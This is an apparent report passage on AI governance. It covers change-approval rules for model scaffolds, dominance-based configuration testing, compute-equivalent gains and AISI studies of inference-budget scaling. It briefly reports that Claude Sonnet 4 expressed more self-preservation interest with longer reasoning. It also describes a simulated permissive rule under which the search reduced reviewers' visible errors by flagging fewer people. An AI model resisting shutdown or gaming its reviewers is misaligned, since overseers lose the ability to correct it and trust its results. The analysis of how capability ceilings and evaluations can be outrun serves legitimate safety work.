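The code covers only models with "systemic risk", which limits it to the most advanced ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the code would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The code also leaves out AI systems that other companies build on those models. American bank supervisors have long expected banks to test and document changes to their models, but Akhtyamov reports that the April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

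### A credit pipeline that may change only its scaffold

No one appears to have published a proposal to approve the most advanced models one configuration at a time. The nearest work is Akhtyamov's simulation, in which an automated credit pipeline is allowed to rewrite its own scaffold but never its weights. He argues that a bank supervisor can review a scaffold change because it is a text edit with a reason and a test result attached, whereas a weight update changes many numbers at once and nobody can break it down into named edits.

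The simulated pipeline screens 23,000 alerts about possible customers, and the software must flag or clear each one. Each alert names a person who may be under sanctions, politically connected or the subject of negative news coverage. Partway through, a regulator reinterprets the rule, for example by raising the ownership threshold from 25% to 40%. The old scaffold now flags too many people, and a search program looks for a repair.

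The program can choose only from a fixed set of edits. It can move the threshold, or add or remove one type of alert. If these edits keep failing, it can replace the whole check with another from a small library. Each proposed edit then faces an admission rule with two parts. Let b be the number of past cases that the edit corrects, w the number that it spoils, and n the number in which the error under repair could occur. The net improvement is

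r = (b − w) / n,

and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero. In addition, the edit may spoil no more than 0.5% of all the cases that the current scaffold gets right.

One rejected edit shows why both parts of the rule are necessary. The program proposed to stop treating official sanctions listings as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points, so the edit easily met the first condition. But it also caused errors in 864 of the 6,696 cases (12.9%) that the scaffold had handled correctly, because it let through people who should have been flagged.

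Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times, with three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity. The admission rule accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on cases held back for checking. He then replaced the rule with a simpler one that accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors. The simpler rule accepted 550 edits, 309 of which were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the pipeline ended up missing more than 10% of the people it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so the program could reduce the errors they saw by flagging fewer people.

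The rule also rejected good edits. When the regulator's change was large and structural, the rule blocked the correct repair in half the runs, because random errors in the simulation pushed the number of spoiled cases over the limit. Doubling the limit to 1% fixed this without admitting any harmful edits. In another test, Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old interpretation, and the rule rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. Someone has to update the test when the standard changes, or the rule will reject edits that correctly apply the new standard.

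These results support the admission rule more than its use on a language model, because the simulation didn't include one. A simple program made the credit decisions, another picked edits at random from the permitted set, and the library already contained the correct repair. A language model that writes free text could propose edits well outside the permitted set. Akhtyamov also calls his check for harmful edits weak, because the held-back cases came from the same data as the cases the rule had used.

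The rule is also unsuited to limiting dangerous capabilities, because it rejects edits that make the pipeline worse at its job. A gate for dangerous capabilities would have to reject edits that make a model too good at something. Such a gate could keep the fixed set of edits, the test before each change and the log. Akhtyamov's log records every accepted and rejected edit before deployment and links each record to the previous one, so removing a record breaks the chain. He suggests that a provider could meet the AI Act's requirement for changes determined in advance by putting the permitted edits and the admission rule in its technical documentation. No regulator has reviewed this idea, and it offers no protection if the host quietly changes the model underneath the scaffold.

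### Testing only the strongest corner

Testing each change before it takes effect is slow if customers make many changes. Evaluators could instead test the most capable configuration in a range once. Say that configuration c′ dominates c if it has the same scaffold and safeguards, every tool that c has, and at least as large a token budget. Suppose that extra tools and tokens never lower the dangerous score:

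if c′ dominates c, then S(m, c) ≤ S(m, c′).

Let c* be the configuration in the range with all the permitted tools and the full budget. If S(m, c*) < T, every configuration that c* dominates is also below the threshold.

This would greatly reduce testing in the earlier example, which had 5 sets of tools, 6 scaffolds, 4 token budgets and 3 safeguard settings. If each set of tools includes the one before it, a single test with the largest set and the largest budget covers 20 configurations. Scaffolds have no natural order from weak to strong, so evaluators need a corner for each scaffold, or for each combination of scaffold and safeguard setting if they want to test safeguards as deployed. Testing every combination takes 18 tests instead of 360. The method resembles a ceiling, except that the developer has defined the strongest configuration, so evaluators don't have to search for it.

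The assumption can fail. A model can ignore a tool it does not need and stop before it runs out of tokens, but in practice models don't always do so. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers the score. In one, the prompt says that the model has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and asks how many fruits the model has. The answer to all 5,000 questions is two.

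Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As the researchers raised its reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with mathematical distractions and to about 80% on those with code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence that a larger budget lowers accuracy, because a model may write more when it is already confused.

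The effect varied by model and task. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the questions with code, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The tasks were designed to produce this failure, and none of them measures a dangerous ability. The results still disprove the claim that a larger budget never lowers a score. The earlier comparison of hospital record systems is a more ordinary example, since models with 13 tools summarized the same charts worse than models with none.

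A corner test fails when the score rises and then falls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) cites research that found accuracy improves with longer reasoning up to a point, then drops as errors accumulate. The following invented case again uses a threshold of 60%.

| Token budget per task | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 41% |
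| 1 million | 62% |
| 10 million | 55% |

Evaluators who tested only the largest budget would authorize the whole range, including a budget at which the model is above the threshold.

Safeguards may add another exception. When a product is tested with its safeguards on, its score depends on both what the model can do and how reliably it refuses. If a model needs some reasoning to recognise a harmful request, it may be easier to misuse with a small reasoning budget than with a large one. Its behaviour can also change with the budget in other ways. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, and they recommend testing models at various reasoning lengths.

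A weaker version of the dominance argument still holds if attackers can lower the budget and switch off tools as they please. The best score they can reach cannot fall when the developer permits more, because all their previous options remain open. But evaluators have to find that score by testing several settings and taking the maximum, since one run at the corner may miss it. In the example, testing all four budgets with the largest set of tools would take 72 tests. That still assumes that extra tools never lower the score. Without that assumption, evaluators would need all 360 tests.

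How far evaluators can rely on the corner therefore depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, so a few checks at smaller budgets may be enough there. Questions about biological threats can depend more on recalled facts, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found that longer reasoning could make answers worse on such tasks. For those questions, evaluators should test the smaller budgets as thoroughly as the largest.

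## The case for measuring changes in equivalent training compute

The EU's code of practice leaves developers to judge which changes are material, so they need a way to compare changes of different kinds. For example, a developer might raise the token limit fivefold and add a debugger, two changes with no common unit. The developer can compare them by expressing each as the multiple of training compute, such as 2 or 10, that would have had the same effect.

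The old assessment still counts as long as a change is equivalent to multiplying training compute by less than a set factor, called the materiality threshold. With a threshold of 4, a reworded system prompt equivalent to 1.2 times the training compute could be used immediately, while a scaffold equivalent to 10 times would need a new assessment first.

This would spare developers the difficult work of finding the strongest configuration anyone could build and of approving every new tool and prompt separately. Evaluators could spend their time on the few changes that improve a model a lot.

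Training compute is a sensible unit because performance rises with it fairly predictably on many kinds of task. It also lets readers compare a change with the gap between familiar models. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) puts the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at roughly 100 times the training compute, so a change equivalent to multiplying training compute by 100 would be like moving up a generation of models.

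### From points to a multiple

The unit is called the compute-equivalent gain, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it. Suppose a developer trained a model with compute F, used as efficiently as possible, and a later change raises its score from p to p*. Let F′ be the training compute that would have produced p* without the change. The gain is

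G = F′ / F.

To find F′, an evaluator needs scores from models in the same family that differ in training compute. The simplest method assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, h. A change worth x points then has a gain of

G = 10^(x/h).

On a task where tenfold training compute adds 10 points, a scaffold that adds 6 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.6, or about 4. If tenfold compute adds 20 points instead, the same scaffold gain is equivalent to a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. Under a materiality threshold of 3, the scaffold would require a new assessment in the first case but not in the second.

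The formula can also show whether a materiality threshold is strict enough. In the invented hacking example, the model scored 46% under the strongest elicitation, and the danger threshold was 60%. If tenfold training compute adds 20 points, the model would reach the danger threshold with a gain of 10^(14/20), or about 5. A gain of 4 would add 12 points and bring the score to 58%, so a materiality threshold of 4 is just strict enough. If the model had scored 52%, a gain of only 2.5 would bring it to 60%, and changes below the materiality threshold could take it past that point. A single materiality threshold for all models is therefore safe only for those far enough below the danger threshold.

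### Gains in published research

Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They relied on published papers and ran no experiments, looking for cases where a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

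Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. It beat a model with 7 times the training compute on question answering, but showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

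When Davidson and colleagues found no suitable pair, they sometimes fitted a line through a few scores. In one paper, a verifier (a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems) was trained with marks for every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, which added about 8 percentage points. In the same paper, a model with 200 times the training compute of a smaller one scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

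| Kind of improvement | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffold | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
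| Choosing among answers | A verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought that together the figures showed the usual size of the benefit. The figures are probably too high, because researchers tend to test a method where it works well and are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison makes the method look good.

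The figure for step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on which models are compared. The original figure came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. Extra training compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. A developer with a materiality threshold of 4 would have ordered a new assessment based on the first set of figures but not the second.

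The survey provides the unit but does not propose a rule for when to reassess. Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators use the best improvements available, treat the result as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer for later improvements. This approach is close to the ceiling strategy.

### Multiples in company policies

Under its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic would evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion, quotes both this policy and a later version. An earlier Google DeepMind framework also used multiples of effective compute to time its evaluations.

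Effective compute adjusts raw compute for better training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase in effective compute. The measure in the 2024 rule left out improvements made after training, according to the forum discussion. A new scaffold, however powerful, therefore did not count towards the multiple of 4, and the policy relied on a time-based trigger to account for it.

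In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough. Anthropic then required a full assessment to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless widely available improvements advanced surprisingly fast. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or a fourfold increase had occurred, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update disputed the criticism.

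In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy, centred on Risk Reports, in which the company considers a model's capabilities together with the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards against them. Anthropic now uses effective compute to help measure the speed of AI progress. If a ninefold increase in a year is normal, an 81-fold increase in a year would count as double the normal rate. Anthropic would treat a doubling as a sign that AI had dramatically accelerated AI research, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of the speed-up.

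A time limit is a sensible substitute for a multiple if improvements arrive at a steady rate. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, published in March 2024 for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks. They were concerned with models that leak or that developers release openly.

They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues, arranged the improvements by date and estimated the total gain available at each point. The total grew by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) per year, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 orders depending on how well they assumed different improvements combine. At the central rate, six months of progress is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, not far from Anthropic's multiple of 4. At the lowest and highest rates, the six-month multiples are 2 and 6.3.

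Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously, because many of their inputs were guesses. Newer techniques also tended to use more inference compute, so part of the trend comes from that extra compute rather than better methods. On the other hand, they had probably missed many improvements whose gain nobody could calculate.

### Why compute spent is a poor guide

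A regulator may prefer a rule based on the compute actually used, because that is easier to audit than an estimated gain. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models take this approach for companies that modify another company's model. As a guide, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its changes used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

Almost all the improvements discussed here would stay below the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, which used the most compute of any in the table, took about 10% of the original training compute and improved results on mathematics tests as much as multiplying training compute by more than 67 would. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1%. A scaffold uses no training compute, so a company could write one in an afternoon, multiply a model's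 performance on some task and have no obligations under a one-third rule.

The guideline determines who is legally responsible for a modified model, not whether the model has become more dangerous, so using it as a materiality threshold would be a mistake. The compute used to modify a model and the resulting compute-equivalent gain can differ by a factor of thousands, and the changes that require the least compute are available to the most people.

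Even for fine-tuning, the final training run may be the smallest part of the work. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training used about 2.5% of the original compute, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved the model as much as increasing its training compute about 10 times. Much of the benefit came from computation that other companies had already done to build the larger models.

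A developer can do something similar with its own model by running it with a large token budget and then training it on its best answers. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this "inference-during-training" and distinguishes it from the computation a model uses to serve customers. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss the computation used to generate the training data.

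### What a larger token budget is worth

Token budgets are the easiest part of a configuration to measure, so they are a good test of this approach. If evaluators knew how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute, they could turn a materiality threshold into a token limit. Customers could then check whether they were within the limit without running any tests.

Later work relies on an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, who examined several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. In one, AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, wrote many candidate programs and submitted ten. A smaller model could match one with ten times its training compute by using about 28 times the inference compute. In another, a program searched through possible moves in the board game Hex. At a low standard of play, it took about 40 times as much search to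 replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Near perfect play, it took much less, and 13 times as much search replaced about a 40-fold increase in training compute.

Their rule of thumb for most language tasks was that a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two more orders of magnitude of inference compute. They expected a larger trade on tasks where a model can make many attempts and easily check each one, with five or six orders of inference compute perhaps replacing three or four of training compute. They had seen this only in coding and formal mathematics, and they had little confidence in the largest figures, which they extrapolated far beyond the data. But they named hacking as another task where such a trade might be possible. An attacker usually knows whether an exploit has worked, so the rule for most language tasks could badly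 understate what a large inference budget adds.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the estimate against newer models that reason at length before they answer. He did the work as a fellow of the technical governance team at MIRI, an AI safety organisation. The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, and he wanted to know whether developers could get around such a limit by using more compute for inference. He collected public benchmark results and sorted them by estimated training compute and number of tokens used.

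Ruiloba Portilla compared two groups of models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The group with more training compute needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, and the other needed 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is only 14.4, or about 1.16 orders. Both rates are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, so the discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion that the old estimate still holds.

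The difference matters for a token limit. If r is the number of orders of inference that replace one order of training, a gain of G corresponds to a token budget G^r times as large. For a materiality threshold of 4:

| Source of the rate | Orders of inference per order of training | Increase in token budget equivalent to a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 1 | 4 times |
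| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 1.16 | 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as reported | 1.4 | 7 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 2 | 16 times |

A developer who raised its token limit tenfold would need a new assessment at the first three rates and not at the fourth. A much lower rate is also possible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning. Ord calculated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from inference. At that rate, doubling the token budget would be equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute.

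Epoch AI found it hard to draw strong conclusions from this, since the charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of training, so Ord's rate is not directly comparable with the others. Still, a token limit based on any single published rate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, supports the same conclusion. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. He suggests that the smaller model uses extra tokens well on easier tasks but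 falls behind on hard ones. If so, tokens are a poor replacement for training on the hardest tasks, and no single rate for converting tokens into training compute fits both tests. Each model's rate of gain comes from only two settings of reasoning effort, so the figure of 5.15 is rough.

Any rate also stops applying once extra tokens no longer help. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use and found that the curve flattened in every half-year period he examined. He concludes that training compute still limits what a model can reach, however long it runs. On most of his benchmarks, though, scores peaked at larger token budgets in later periods.

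These plateaus are weak evidence about any one model. The runs at different token levels often come from different models, and a model may use many tokens because it's struggling. The UK AI Security Institute's budget curves, discussed in the next section, are more direct evidence on whether a model stops improving. Ruiloba Portilla also studied only single runs, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson found their largest trades with repeated attempts. His benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

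### One multiple for many skills

The gain from a change can vary widely from task to task. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the LATS agent at more than 10 on a coding test and about 400 on a test of multi-step questions, though the second figure comes from a line fitted to two points. For the fine-tuning on scientific papers, a fitted line gave a gain of 5 on one mathematics test and 1,700 on another. They considered some of their fitted figures implausibly high.

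A high gain may also mean only that extra training compute does little for the task. If ten times the compute adds one point, a prompt that adds 3 points has a gain of 1,000. On one test of step-by-step reasoning, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so a better score counted as less compute. The prompt helped a great deal, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. A developer who applied the rule mechanically would have allowed the change.

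For some tasks, the gain cannot be meaningfully expressed as training compute. A model without a command line cannot break into a network, however much compute went into its training, so no value of F′ matches what an agent can do. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead. This fits a reassessment rule quite well, because the starting point is a configuration that evaluators have already assessed, which for hacking would normally be an agent. The developer would then need scores for that agent when it runs on models with different amounts of training, which few published papers report.

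Averaging over benchmarks can also hide a large gain on one dangerous skill. Suppose a new debugger has a gain of 16 on finding software flaws and no effect on four other skills. The geometric mean, which is the natural average for multiples, is 16^(1/5), or about 1.7. The change would stay below a threshold of 4 despite the large gain on the one skill that evaluators were worried about. Lifland and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their forecast to estimate gains on an "average task". They reduced a web-browsing tool's gain of 20 on question answering to 8 because they thought the tool would help less on other tasks. That is reasonable in a forecast of general progress, but a safety rule should use the largest gain on any dangerous skill.

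Evaluators could avoid the averaging problem by calculating a separate gain for each dangerous domain and reassessing if any gain exceeds the threshold, but this removes much of the reason for converting to compute. In the hacking example, the model was 14 points below the danger threshold. If evaluators have measured a scaffold on the hacking tasks themselves, they can check directly whether it adds 14 points, and converting those points into training compute and back adds no information.

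The conversion is useful when evaluators want to predict the result of an expensive test from a cheap one. Suppose a scaffold has a gain of 4 on an ordinary coding benchmark, and tenfold training compute adds 20 points on the hacking tasks. Evaluators would predict that the scaffold raises the hacking score by 12 points, from 46% to 58%. If the scaffold suits hacking and its true gain there is 16, the score actually rises by 24 points, to 70%. The prediction depends on the gain being similar on both tests, and the published figures give little reason to expect that.

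Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the unit while using it. They tentatively recommended that later work focus on raw performance, and that anyone interested in a specific domain analyse benchmarks from that domain. They still saw some value in using the measure for small changes to a model. A materiality threshold is meant for small changes, so their criticism does not rule out using the gain as a first screen, as long as the cheap benchmark tests a skill close to the dangerous one.

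The developer would also have to remeasure the gain for each new model. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning helps large models more than small ones, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. But according to Lifland and colleagues, OpenAI has said that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer makes three changes in a year, each with a gain of 2. With a materiality threshold of 4, none of them triggers a new assessment. If the gains multiply, the final configuration has a gain of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 over the one that evaluators assessed. In the hacking example, that would raise the score from 46% to 64%, past the danger threshold.

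Gains may not multiply fully, because two improvements often fix the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues allowed for this by counting the largest gain in full and giving each further one less weight. With gains sorted from largest to smallest, their formula for the total is

G = G₀ × G₁^k × G₂^(k²) × …

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well improvements combine. They chose 0.6, which they called arbitrary. For three changes with a gain of 2, this gives a total of 3.9, just under the threshold of 4. With k at 0.8, the top of the range they thought defensible, the total is 5.4. The verdict on the year's changes would therefore depend on a number that nobody has measured well.

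The little evidence available includes at least one case in which the gains from two techniques multiplied fully. On a test of multi-step questions, Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain of 4 times for the ReAct scaffold alone, about 400 times for LATS alone, and about 1,850 times for the two together. Full multiplication would give 1,600. They had expected the two to combine poorly. Villalobos and Atkinson found that two techniques in Hex also combined almost completely, but they regarded this as a special case because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other.

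A developer can avoid the question by comparing each new configuration with the last one that evaluators assessed in full, rather than the one before it. It would then measure the three changes together, and if their combined gain was above 4, the third change would trigger the assessment. Anthropic's 2024 rule measured effective compute this way, counting from the last comprehensive assessment. The FDA's rule for comparing new medical devices with earlier ones prevents the same kind of drift.

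This works for changes that the developer makes or can see, but customers' own scaffolds might add to improvements the developer has already made. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse what customers send and receive, and restrict access when they notice a risky enhancement. If the weights are public, nobody can track the improvements this way. The developer would have to estimate the outside improvements and give the assessment an expiry date. At the central rate in SaferAI's forecast, these improvements would reach a total gain of 4 in about seven months, or in four and a half months at the highest rate.

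## Does the ceiling hold when inference budgets grow?

In the invented hacking example, the model solved 46% of the tasks at the largest token budget the evaluators tried, and they added a 10-point margin to set the ceiling at 56%. An attacker with more money can run the same agent for longer. If the score had stopped rising before the evaluators reached their largest budget, running the agent longer won't raise it. If the score was still rising, the margin has to cover the gain from a bigger budget as well as the gain from any better scaffold the evaluators missed.

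Evaluators can check whether a ceiling holds by plotting the score against tokens used and looking for a plateau, where more tokens no longer help. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in pooled results from many models, but a ceiling applies to one model. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI plotted curves for individual models in June 2026.

### One scaffold, five runs per task

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), HealthBench (medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. The experiment left out the exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by guessing repeatedly.

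All six models ran in the same ReAct-style scaffold with context compaction. Each model ran five times on every task in each of two feedback conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, the researchers scored each run by its best answer.

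They then compared the score at the budget typical of published evaluations with the score at their own cap. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
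| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues do not define the figures after the ± sign. They averaged the gains across models, so these figures probably show how much the gains varied between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the ± figure is almost as large as the average gain, which suggests that some models gained little and others 20 points or more.

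The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench doesn't establish a plateau, because the cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because much of that improvement comes before the typical budgets in the table, so a comparison that starts at those budgets may show only a small gain.

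### The test for a plateau

The researchers also measured how fast each curve was rising when it ended. If y(B) is the score at budget B, the rate of growth at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a curve as flat if g was below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, this means that the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget.

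This test also uses cybersecurity results that AISI had collected earlier, under similar rules and with feedback. The results cover ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string) with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million.

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing a high share of the attack.

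The other benchmarks were less uniform. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens.

A few late successes can decide the result. Each model has 355 runs, five at each of 71 tasks, so one more success adds 0.28 percentage points. One success gives a g of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two put the model over it. The capture-the-flag result therefore means that each of the ten models succeeded in at least two runs between 25 and 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, one extra step out of 32 in one of the five runs is enough to cross the threshold. These late successes show that the evaluators had not found the maximum,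 but the test alone doesn't show that the maximum was much higher.

### What a flat curve leaves open

A curve can also flatten because the test's rules end runs before they use their whole budget. To avoid unproductive loops, the researchers had a second model end a run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving, about a third of the runs without feedback continued until the tokens ran out. Repetition is some evidence that the model had no better answer, but another prompt or scaffold might have produced one.

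The researchers also split each benchmark's full budget among ten separate runs instead of one long one, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. Although HealthBench had the flattest curve of all, its average rose from 50% to 78%, with an above-median score counted as a success.

Splitting the inference budget did not always help. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so evaluators who want the maximum have to try both.

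Other features of the study may overstate what an attacker could do. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points with feedback but only 8.3 without it. Hackers get such feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone who asks for advice on a laboratory procedure may have to carry out the procedure to learn whether the advice was right. Even without feedback, the researchers credited each run with its best answer, which a real user might not recognise. When they scored the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

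The FrontierMath result is also fragile. With only 12 tasks, each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on what simple, reproducible methods can achieve, because they used one scaffold and no elaborate search strategies. If a score is still rising as the inference budget grows, that is strong evidence that the tested score is too low to serve as a ceiling. A score that levels off is only weak evidence that it is high enough, since other scaffolds or search strategies might still raise it.

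### AISI's hacking budgets

Some of the cybersecurity data came from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study published in March 2026 with the AI security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its own private tasks, AISI with up to 50 million tokens and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points.

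The capture-the-flag curves in the June study do not independently confirm the March result, because the studies share data. Newer models also gained more from long runs on Irregular's tasks, which are separate. AISI cautions that both organisations made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

According to AISI, until late 2025 extra budget mostly added cost, because models lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. Newer models can make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. So a plateau in last year's model is a poor guide to this year's, as is a safety margin based on how far outsiders exceeded last year's test results. McFadyen and colleagues found the same trend on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the rank correlation between a model's release date and how steeply its performance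 rose with budget was 0.94.

Later work by AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its danger threshold at two hours, the model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one. A task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

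Larger budgets also weaken Clymer's case for letting a red team stand in for the attackers. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that more processing time improves results even if the attacker is no more skilled, so funding increasingly matters more than expertise. A red team of 100 contractors could be better at hacking than every likely attacker and still score lower than one who buys more tokens.

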